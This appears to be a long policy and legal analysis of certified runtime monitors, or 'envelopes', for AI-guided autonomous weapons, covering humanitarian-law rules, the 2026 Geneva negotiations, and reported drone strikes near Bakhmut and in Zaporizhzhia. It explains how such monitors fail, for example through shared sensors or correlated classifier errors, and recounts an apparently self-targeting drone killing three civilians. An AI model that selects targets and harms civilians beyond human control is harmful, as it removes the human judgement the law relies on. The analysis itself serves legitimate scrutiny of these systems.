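Both monitors prevented every collision. Perception Simplex usually stopped for the obstacle in the next lane as well, because it could not locate the lanes. Synergistic Simplex takes the lane markings from the neural network, so it could often ease off the throttle instead of braking. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither design completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulator, where the monitor could report the obstacle to the planner, the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

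Ten runs provide limited evidence, because a monitor that failed one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten if the runs were independent. The proof is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the obstacles do not move toward the car and that no sensor fails.

Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use a learned output only if the function producing it neither feeds the supervised function nor depends on it. Lane detection qualifies, but it uses the same sensors as the supervised function, obstacle detection, so this independence would not protect the car from a faulty sensor. Bansal and colleagues also assume that the lane markings are correct. They prove that if lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex, though never riskier than the network alone.

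### Checking what it is

The argument that a car can ignore classification does not apply to attacks, because a weapon has to hit something. A car's destination is fixed in advance, and the car treats every solid object as something to avoid. A weapon that did the same would never attack. To enforce a limit on target types, a weapon's monitor has to identify which objects the weapon may hit.

Engineers can say exactly which laser measurements would support the claim that an obstacle is present, because the claim is about geometry. Whether a person is a combatant depends on facts such as whether they belong to an armed force, are taking part in the fighting or are trying to surrender, and two people with the same shape, clothing and equipment can differ in all of these. No sensor measures combatant status, so engineers cannot write an exact test for it and prove that the monitor performs that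 test.

A designer could have the monitor check a physical property instead of whether the target is lawful. For a weapon that homes on radar signals, like the Harpy, a monitor could check that the signal's frequency matches that of a listed air-defence radar. Engineers could prove that the weapon attacks only sources that pass this check, within the receiver's measured error. But the proof would not show that every such source is a lawful target. Similarly, a check for tracked vehicles more than six metres long would be just as precise, but it would also admit a large excavator.

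The monitor could instead accept the learned classifier's own label, but it would then inherit the classifier's errors. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem, in which later reasoning is formally correct but starts from a wrong picture of the world. The conditions in Synergistic Simplex also rule this out, because the monitor would depend on the function it supervises. The certificate would also have to assume that the classifier is right, so it would no longer hold for every output of the learned component.

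A second neural network could check the first, but the bound from Sizewell B would not help, because nobody could plausibly claim that either network was perfect. Suppose that 2% of images are hard, perhaps because of camouflage or dust, and that each network mislabels 40% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Each network is then wrong about once in 100 images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about once in 10,000 images. But the same images are hard for both networks, so both are wrong about once in 310 images, even if their errors are independent among the hard images and among the rest.

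A second network may still be useful as a veto. The certificate should then separate the limits on place and time, which hold for any output of the learned component, from the limit on target type, which depends on measured error rates. A certifier would want to know which objects, weather and deception the tests covered, because the error rates could differ on another battlefield.

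## Does a certified envelope make a weapon's effects foreseeable?

A lawyer who reviews such a weapon must decide whether proved limits on where and when it can attack, together with measured error rates for target recognition, let commanders foresee its effects well enough to use it lawfully. The answer depends mostly on what is in the engagement zone besides the intended targets.

### Where the law requires foresight

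Each of the relevant rules requires someone to judge an attack before it happens. This implies that the attack's effects must be foreseeable, though none of the rules contains that word.

Reviewers assessing a new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", which requires forecasting what the weapon will do. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits the forecast to the weapon's normal use, as reviewers anticipate it at the time of the review, so they need not consider every possible misuse. For a loitering munition, though, normal use includes long searches, jamming and enemies who disguise their vehicles.

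Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, if the weapon cannot be directed at one, or if it uses a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". An attacker who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot show that its effects can be limited.

A limit on a weapon's effects may still be too loose. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired rockets carrying bomblets at Zagreb from near their maximum range, killing seven people. In the case against the Serb leader Milan Martić, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets in the city from that distance. The attackers could predict that the rockets would land somewhere in Zagreb, but the city was full of civilians.

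Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify targets and weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected", so they have to forecast that harm. The duty to cancel applies once the attack is under way. Verification is the harder duty to satisfy with an envelope, because it requires identifying an object, and the envelope's boundary can only establish the object's location.

| Rule | What someone must judge in advance | What an envelope contributes |
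|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Whether normal use would break the law | Limits on place and time that apply to every use |
| Article 51(4) | Whether the attacker can aim the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects | A limit on the effects, but no specific objective |
| Article 57, verification | Whether the objectives are military | A smaller area for planners to check |
| Article 57, proportionality | How much civilian harm to expect | The largest area where harm can occur, but no probabilities |

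### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. Customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, still binds them. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law lists the ban on indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects cannot be limited, and the rules on proportionality and precautions. The United States has criticised the study's methods but accepts that distinction and proportionality apply to its forces.

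It is less clear whether customary international law requires a state to review new weapons. Türkiye raised the point on 4 September 2026, a few hours before an expert group in Geneva adopted a text on autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that each state would conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations, and that accepting the text did not mean accepting its contents as settled customary law.

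States outside the Protocol can still require reviews under their own regulations, as the United States does. A 2025 draft resolution of the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. A state cannot follow that principle without examining the weapon in some way.

### Outputs and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's outputs or effects. People can anticipate one without the other, since a network's output is a label, a score or a pair of coordinates, while its effect may be a burnt-out truck or a dead passenger.

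Suppose a munition searches a stretch of desert that holds only an enemy armoured column. We can foresee that anything it destroys will be a military vehicle, even though we cannot predict its route or which vehicle it will hit. At Minab, by contrast, the missiles followed their planned course and hit a school.

Holland Michel calls a system technically predictable if it performs in use as well as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A recogniser that consistently mislabels one image in 100 is technically predictable, even though nobody knows which image it will mislabel next.

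A proved envelope limits the effects of outputs that nobody predicted, but it improves neither kind of predictability. Lawyers disagree about how much foresight that limit gives a commander.

### The case for relying on the envelope

Article 51(4) refers to effects that an attacker cannot limit, and the proportionality rule refers to harm that an attacker expects. Neither rule requires anyone to explain how a guidance system produced a command. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* similarly says that the law of war binds people and does not require weapons to make legal determinations. On this view, the commander makes the legal judgement when choosing the zone and the period, and the envelope keeps the weapon within those limits.

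Commanders also use many weapons whose behaviour they know only within bounds. They may know that half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point, but not where the next one will fall. A navy that lays mines does not know which ship will set one off. A Brimstone crew could choose a search area and leave the missile to find a vehicle there. Even when commanding people, an officer may order a platoon to attack enemy vehicles on a road until dusk without knowing which ones will appear.

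The limits still hold after engineers retrain the network, as long as the certificate's conditions are met, whereas test results apply only to the version tested. A reviewer could therefore approve the limits once and re-examine only the evidence on target recognition after each retraining. This would save a lot of work for a force that retrains its networks every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage.

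In 2023, states in the Geneva expert group agreed by consensus that they should, where necessary, limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. A monitor can enforce the limits on duration and geographical scope, and it can enforce the limit on scale by counting attacks.

### What a boundary leaves unknown

A boundary does not determine which object the weapon will hit, when it will attack within the permitted period, or how often it will choose the wrong target over a campaign. A commander who knows only the boundary knows the worst that could happen, but not how likely it is.

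The comparison with artillery is also imperfect, because a recogniser's mistakes depend on what objects look like. Shells scatter around a chosen target regardless of who is nearby, so a bus 400 metres away is fairly safe. If a recogniser selects the target and the bus resembles a troop carrier, the weapon may attack it anywhere in the zone, and every munition with the same software may make the same mistake. An enemy can cause such mistakes on purpose by making military vehicles look civilian or civilian ones look military.

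The platoon leader is not a close comparison either, because a human subordinate can see that a bus is full of schoolchildren, knows that the law forbids attacking it, and may face trial for doing so. The officer who gave the order relied on the subordinate's judgement as well as on the boundary.

Users of older autonomous weapons had other ways to foresee their effects. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that users of existing defensive systems are usually in the same place as the weapon, so they notice when the surroundings change and can switch it off. These systems also have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, such as a projectile in the sky, so operators are more likely to understand what might make them fire. A loitering munition with a learned recogniser has neither advantage. An envelope partly compensates for the user's distance from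 the weapon, because it limits how far and for how long things can go wrong, but it does not simplify the target profile.

Supporters of the envelope can correctly reply that it doesn't matter which object the network selects if planners have verified before launch that every object in the zone is a lawful target. But planners can do this only when the zone is small enough, and the period short enough, for them to know what will be there.

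### Four military vehicles and a bus

In a hypothetical case, a munition with one warhead may attack once, anywhere in a zone, during a half-hour period. Planners have confirmed that the zone contains four enemy military vehicles and nothing else. The monitor works, and every condition on the certificate is met.

The munition can destroy one of the four vehicles, miss and hit open ground, or not attack at all. The commander considers each result and, if all of them would be lawful, can approve the attack without knowing which vehicle the network will choose. A proof about the network would therefore add almost nothing to the legal case.

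Each result needs its own assessment, however. If one vehicle is parked against a family's house, destroying it may cause excessive harm even though destroying any of the other three would not. The commander can't average the harm over the four, because the munition will hit only one and it may be the one beside the house. The planner should put an exclusion zone around the house or call off the attack.

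A bus now enters the zone, and the possibilities are these:

| What the munition could hit | Would the attack be lawful? | What the commander needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A military vehicle in the open | Yes | Nothing more about the network |
| A military vehicle beside a house | Only if the expected harm is not excessive | An estimate for that vehicle |
| Open ground, after a miss | Usually | How far the blast and fragments reach |
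| The bus, carrying soldiers to the front | Probably | Whether the soldiers are still on board |
| The bus, carrying civilians | No | How likely the network is to choose it |

The envelope would now permit an attack on civilians, because the bus is inside the zone during the half-hour. The commander needs either evidence about the network or some way to get the bus out of the zone.

#### How likely is the bus?

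Suppose tests show that the recogniser accepts 90% of military vehicles as targets and 1% of buses. The munition looks once at each of the five objects in random order and attacks the first one it accepts. The bus has a one in five chance of being in each position, and the munition reaches it only if the recogniser has rejected everything before it. The chance that the munition attacks the bus is

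(1/5) × 0.01 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1² + 0.1³ + 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.22%,

or about one in 450. The zone and the period are the same in each row below, but the risk to the bus is not:

| Conditions | Chance of attacking the bus |
|---|---|
| As tested | 0.2% |
| Camouflage: the recogniser accepts only 30% of military vehicles | 0.6% |
| Dust: the recogniser accepts 10% of buses | 2.2% |
| The military vehicles leave, and the munition looks at the bus 20 times | 18% |

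Camouflage puts the bus in more danger because the munition rejects more of its proper targets and keeps looking. The danger is greater still in the last row, because a munition circling over an empty zone gets many looks at the only vehicle left, each with a 1% chance of error. The 18% assumes that each look is independent. If the recogniser makes the same mistake about the same bus every time, the chance stays closer to 1%, but some buses are then almost certain to be attacked. A designer could reduce the risk by limiting the number of looks as well as the time.

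#### What the law makes of a small chance

No treaty gives an acceptable probability. One could treat the risk to the bus as expected harm. With 20 passengers and a 0.22% chance, the expected number of deaths is about 0.04, which few commanders would call excessive for destroying a military vehicle.

This reasoning uses the wrong rule. Proportionality covers incidental harm, such as the harm to a passer-by when a lawful target explodes. If the munition selects the bus, the bus is the target, and military advantage cannot justify targeting civilians. A mistake does not by itself make an attack unlawful, but the attackers must have done everything feasible to verify that the target was a military objective. If they could have waited ten minutes for the bus to leave, a low error rate is a poor justification for attacking sooner.

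It is usually better to set the limits so that every permitted result would be lawful. Planners can shrink the zone until it holds only the four vehicles, or shorten the period. If civilian vehicles enter at random once every two hours on average, the chance that one arrives is about 22% in half an hour and 4% in five minutes. A shorter period therefore reduces how much the commander has to rely on the recogniser.

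Drawing one zone around several targets in a town may also conflict with Article 51(5)(a), which classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separated military objectives in a town as a single objective. It is unclear whether this rule would cover one munition that strikes one vehicle. Sending twenty munitions into a zone covering several streets would be closer to what the drafters had in mind.

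### Reviewers, commanders and courts

Different people have to foresee different things, and an envelope helps some of them more than others.

#### The reviewer

William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force and the author of standard works on weapons law, links the review of an autonomous weapon to the precautions its users can take. Over remote desert or open sea, planners may be able to establish in advance that no civilians will be at risk, but in a town they rarely can. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether planners could use the weapon lawfully in any realistic circumstances, and what limits would confine it to them.

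An envelope suits this approach because the reviewer can make those limits conditions that the machine enforces. An approval might cover zones below a certain size, for up to half an hour, in places where surveillance has shown no civilian traffic. The last condition still depends on people, since no monitor can check whether anyone did the surveillance.

The reviewer also has to consider the whole fleet. If forces launch 1,000 munitions into zones that each contain a bus, and each munition has the 0.22% chance of hitting it given above, the chance that at least one bus is hit is about 89%. The reviewer could foresee such a strike even though no single commander could. If the strike broke the law, the state would be responsible whether or not anyone intended it, but Article 36 sets no penalty for a reviewer who got the forecast wrong.

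It is also unclear how much equipment a review must cover. The characterisation that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026 describes a "combination" of weapons and components that can select and engage a target. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could include parts of a network that merely might contribute to an attack, and so could subject them to Article 36 review. A database that supplies a monitor with its no-strike list might then need a review too, which would be sensible if the design's safety depends on that list.

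#### The commander

A commander's expectations about an attack must be reasonable, but they need not be correct in every respect. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. If a weapon chooses its own target, a commander who has only a map of its operating zone is not well informed about it.

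In *Algorithmic Fog of War*, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers (2021) examine how opaque models affect the legal duties that apply during development, before deployment and after it. They find that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that a lack of foreseeability and explainability obstructs key duties so much that using a fully opaque system could break the law. A certified envelope makes a system less opaque in one respect, since the commander knows where and when it can attack. To judge the risk to the bus, the commander also needs to know the recogniser's error rates in conditions like today's and how many times it will look.

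A delegation in Geneva argued for a similar standard, saying the important thing was for a system to be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. Under this standard, how predictable a system must be depends on the decision. The commander with a bus in the zone needs far more information about the network than the commander of the desert attack, who needs very little.

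If a certificate calls a weapon "safe" and omits its error rate on buses, a commander who relied on it may have acted reasonably. The fault would then lie with the people who wrote the certificate or decided what training to give.

#### The criminal court

Criminal liability requires more than a wrong prediction of a weapon's effects. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime if the accused intentionally directed the attack against them. For many crimes, the Statute also treats a person as intending a consequence if they knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events, which the court's judges have generally read to mean near certainty. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the court.

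In a 2021 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, Marta Bo examined whether that crime can cover people who deploy an autonomous weapon knowing that it might attack civilians. The mental element is difficult to establish because such people accept a risk without wanting the result. A commander who accepts a 0.2% risk to a bus does not expect the munition to hit it, and even 18% is far from certainty. Some other courts have a lower threshold. In the Galić case, the tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough, but not negligence.

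A harmful strike by a weapon with an envelope could therefore be foreseeable to the reviewer, and arguably to the commander, without anyone having committed a crime. The envelope might also make some prosecutions easier, because the monitor's settings record what the commander chose. If someone drew the zone around a busy market or turned off the limit on the number of looks, prosecutors would have better evidence of what that person knew than they usually get from a radio log.

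### What the US directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, comes close to requiring an envelope. The 2023 edition requires sufficient confidence that a weapon will keep to the commander's intended "timeframe and geographic area" and other relevant constraints or, if it cannot, will "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 edition mentioned only the timeframe.

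Runtime assurance is an obvious way to meet that clause, but meeting it would not satisfy the rest of the directive. A neighbouring clause requires confidence that weapons will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The Pentagon therefore wants evidence about the recogniser as well as the boundary. If machine learning changes how a system operates, testers must examine it again to confirm that it keeps its safety features and still works as intended, so approval of a network does not carry over to a retrained version.

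The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence". It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not explicitly require a person to approve each target. A commander could arguably exercise that judgement by choosing the zone. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so in practice they decide whether an envelope is enough.

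The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in September. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS), citing a Washington Post report, says it had not appeared by late that month. It seems not to have appeared by early December either, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new four-star command for drones and autonomous weapons. The 2023 text is still the best public guide to US policy, though an unpublished revision could already exist.

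NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes another US document, the unreleased targeting doctrine of April 2026, as stating that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

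### What the Red Cross and campaigners want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would not consider a boundary enough. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. An envelope does more to limit effects than to help a commander anticipate them. In the zone with the bus, the envelope limits the effects, but the commander cannot anticipate which of two very different results will occur.

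The ICRC also wants states to use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and they can stop being targets without looking any different. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to have become a civilian object, though it may be abandoned or out of action.

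This rule would remove the bus from the list of permitted targets, but the bus could still be in the zone, and the weapon could still attack it if the recogniser mistook it for a troop carrier. As with any limit on target types, a monitor cannot enforce this rule with as much certainty as it can enforce a geofence.

The ICRC also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. Such a weapon could attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A smaller zone puts fewer people at risk, but a soldier can still surrender anywhere inside it.

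Campaigners go further, partly for reasons unrelated to error rates. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to allow the rest only with such control. It objects to what it calls digital dehumanisation, which even a perfectly accurate weapon could involve. Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, argues that users can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if the system is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

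This is the main disagreement with those who would rely on the envelope, who think commanders can foresee effects well enough without being able to predict the network. The desert case supports them, because a treaty that required predictable outputs everywhere would forbid some attacks whose every possible result is lawful. But the bus case supports the campaigners. If a treaty required only a boundary, it would permit using the weapon where it could target a bus, even if nobody had measured how likely it was to hit one.

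### The words that left the Geneva text

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons argued for years over how to word a requirement on the effects of autonomous weapons. In 2024 the expert group's draft required those effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Russia strongly opposed that paragraph, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*. By December 2025 the group had reached provisional consensus on the formulations in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), on the understanding that no part was final until the whole was. That version still restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC found that the July 2026 draft lacked this restriction.

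The July draft came closest to settling what an envelope would have to achieve. As the ICRC describes it, paragraph 32 barred the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit. Paragraph 39 also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. A certified envelope might have largely satisfied paragraph 32, but it could not have satisfied paragraph 39, because that paragraph applied to the target recogniser itself.

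Paragraph 39 grew weaker over the last two days of talks. On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not consider its terms agreed concepts of humanitarian law. He had also softened a requirement to ensure understanding of the weapon into one to ensure that it "can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In another United Nations transcript, from that afternoon, Peru's delegate still praised the draft's provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile's delegate regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing.

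The rest had gone by the time the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, reports that those two delegations removed "predictable" and "reliable", as well as a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Its account relies on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks, and neither government responded to its questions. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, confirms that both countries favour national guidelines over binding international rules and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement.

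Some of the idea survived in other words. Presenting the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said its measures to reduce risk rested on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances can be understood (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The ban in paragraph 32 probably survived too. Türkiye listed that paragraph among the mandatory ones a few hours before adoption, and Human Rights Watch says the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

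These changes make an envelope more attractive to a state that wants to field such a weapon, because the words that applied directly to target selection are gone and the remaining language refers to effects, which a boundary limits. But a commander who sends a munition into the zone with the bus would still have trouble claiming to understand its anticipated effects without knowing how the recogniser treats buses. The report is not binding, so the existing duties to verify targets and limit effects are unchanged.

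The adopted text leaves out of the definition some weapons used against a "specific group of targets". The chair recorded in the 4 September transcript that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined this group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category within which the system chooses its own targets does not count. The weapon may therefore fall outside the definition if planners have identified the four vehicles and assigned it to attack those, but it stays within the definition if they assign it to attack any military vehicle in the zone, however small the zone is.

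### The November mandate

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose author openly favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Between two and half past three on the final morning, the parties replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference, agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

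They gave the expert group two years to do so. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

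Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. States that want predictability back in the text will have to persuade the governments that had it removed.

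## Where do fixed limits and lawful conduct come apart?

Planners fix most of a weapon's limits before launch, but whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that can change until the weapon hits. A monitor that enforces those limits perfectly can therefore permit an unlawful attack or block a lawful one.

| | The law allows the attack | The law forbids the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The envelope allows it** | An enemy soldier in the engagement zone | The same soldier, after he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands |
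| **The envelope forbids it** | A mortar firing from just outside the zone | A working hospital on the no-strike list |

### Unlawful attacks inside the envelope

The simplest case is a civilian who enters the zone after launch, and the earlier bus example shows how much then depends on the recogniser. But a person's legal status can also change even if they don't move. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. A civilian who takes up arms loses protection while they take part in the fighting.

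In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drone's operators, who were watching him on video, dropped a note telling him to follow the aircraft. A weapon with the same camera but no link to an operator could have killed him while staying within its limits on location and time, even though he was trying to surrender.

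Supporters of such weapons can answer that artillery also kills soldiers who might have wanted to surrender, and that this does not make shelling a trench unlawful. Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering or helpless, and a gunner ten kilometres away usually can't see them. The comparison is weaker for a weapon that selects individuals by camera, because the image it uses to find a soldier may also show his raised hands. It is unsettled whether a commander who chose that weapon can rely on its inability to interpret the image.

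A zone can also turn several attacks into one. Suppose four enemy vehicles stand in different streets of a town, near the corners of a square 600 metres on each side, with homes between them. If planners draw one zone around all four and send in munitions to attack any military vehicle they find, the planners may breach Article 51(5)(a), the rule against treating separate objectives as one.

The Protocol does not say how far apart the objectives must be. The US delegation that helped negotiate the rule understood the required distance to be at least enough for the attacker to strike each objective separately. On that reading, the rule gets stricter as weapons get more precise, since a force that can hit each vehicle individually has less justification for targeting the whole square. The monitor would not detect a breach, because every munition would stay inside the zone planners assigned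 it.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the test involved ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator Mode". Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* says that in that mode the drones searched for targets inside a defined area and nobody had a connection to them. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". He added that his company had not repeated the trial.

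These claims come from a maker of such drones, who has an interest in selling them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports at least two deaths. Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*, a news aggregator's summary, says that later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. The drones sent back no video, so it is an inference that their software selected those soldiers and that the drones hit nothing else.

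If the account is accurate, the outcome may still have been lawful. Enemy soldiers at the front are ordinary military targets, and the planners may have known that no civilians were there. But the weapon Kokhanovskyy describes was confined to an area and did not check who was inside it. The same settings would have let it attack a medic, a civilian who had stayed behind or a soldier trying to surrender.

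Sending ten drones also raised the chance that one would find a wounded man, because a soldier injured by an early drone could still be lying in the area when a later one arrived. Article 40 of the Protocol forbids ordering that there be no survivors. Kokhanovskyy's remark to a journalist was not an order, but a commander who gave it as an instruction would risk breaking that rule.

### The drone at the petrol station

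On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

The claim that the drone chose its own target comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. Some of the findings are much firmer than others:

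| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The drone missed the station and killed three civilians | Ukrainian officials and press reports that name the victims |
| Similar drones carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for an operator | Investigators examined the wreckage, reporters photographed two of the computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| The software held terrain images and code for recognising certain objects | Ukrainian officials and specialists who read an unencrypted module |
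| The drone selected its final target itself, probably propane tanks | An inference from the other evidence |

Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. The missing antennas alone would not prove that the drone chose a target, because a drone can also fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is better evidence, but its description comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India. Together, these findings make it likely, though not certain, that software made the final choice.

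That choice was only part of what went wrong. Russian operators had first sent the drone to a petrol station. A petrol station can become a military objective, for example if army vehicles refuel there, but none of these reports mentions military use of this one. If it was purely civilian, the attack was already unlawful when the operators chose it as the target. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. A remotely piloted drone could have made the same error.

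Different limits would have affected the two strikes differently:

| Limit | Near Bakhmut | In Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| A geofence around the chosen place | Probably no change, since the drones reportedly searched a defined area | Might have stopped the drone short of the building if the boundary had excluded it |
| A ban on targeting people | Would have forbidden the attacks on soldiers, but not on the truck | No change, if the drone was looking for propane tanks |
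| Only objects that are military by nature | Would have protected the soldiers, and perhaps an ordinary truck | Would have excluded civilian propane tanks |
| A safety margin around homes | No change if no homes were nearby | Would probably have ruled out the attack |
| A shorter time limit | Less time for people to arrive or surrender | Probably no change, because the building was there all along |
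| An operator's approval shortly before impact | A chance to notice a surrender | A chance to abort, if the operator wanted to |

The table assumes that whoever launches the weapon sets the limits in good faith. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local officials, Russian tests in the area also targeted petrol stations, fuel distributors and propane tanks. If planners chose these places deliberately, they would have had no reason to put them on a no-strike list. An envelope can make a weapon follow its operators' decisions more closely, whether or not those decisions are lawful.

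### Lawful attacks outside the envelope

#### Hospitals that lose protection

A hospital on a no-strike list can in rare cases become a lawful target. Under the Geneva Conventions, it loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts outside its humanitarian work that harm the enemy, such as firing mortars from the roof. Treating wounded soldiers or storing small arms taken from them does not remove that protection. The attacker must also give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Troops taking fire from the building may be unable to wait.

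Software could check part of this procedure. A commander could sign a record stating that fighters were using the hospital and that a warning went out at 08:00 and expired at 20:00. The monitor could verify the signature and keep the hospital off limits until 20:00. But it could not check whether the report was true or whether the staff had received the warning.

If the fighters heed the warning and leave at 19:00, a monitor that lifts the limit at 20:00 would permit an unlawful attack on a hospital full of patients. Someone therefore has to check the building again at the deadline. Even if the fighters are still there, the attacker must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to patients, so an expired warning should not count as permission to attack.

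#### Civilian objects that become military objectives

Bridges, factories and houses change status more often. Article 52(2) of the Protocol treats an object as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A house can meet that test while a sniper is using it and fail it after he leaves. If an attacker doubts whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is making such a contribution, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

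A monitor that rejects every house as a target will block some lawful attacks, but one that accepts a house after a single report of a sniper may rely on outdated information. The presumption in favour of civilian use is a good reason to make the stricter monitor the default.

#### Defence across a boundary

Suppose a convoy is driving near the eastern edge of an engagement zone when a mortar opens fire from 300 metres outside the zone. The mortar is a lawful target, but the convoy's autonomous munition may not attack it. If headquarters takes six minutes to extend the zone and the mortar crew leaves after four, the crew will get away and may attack again.

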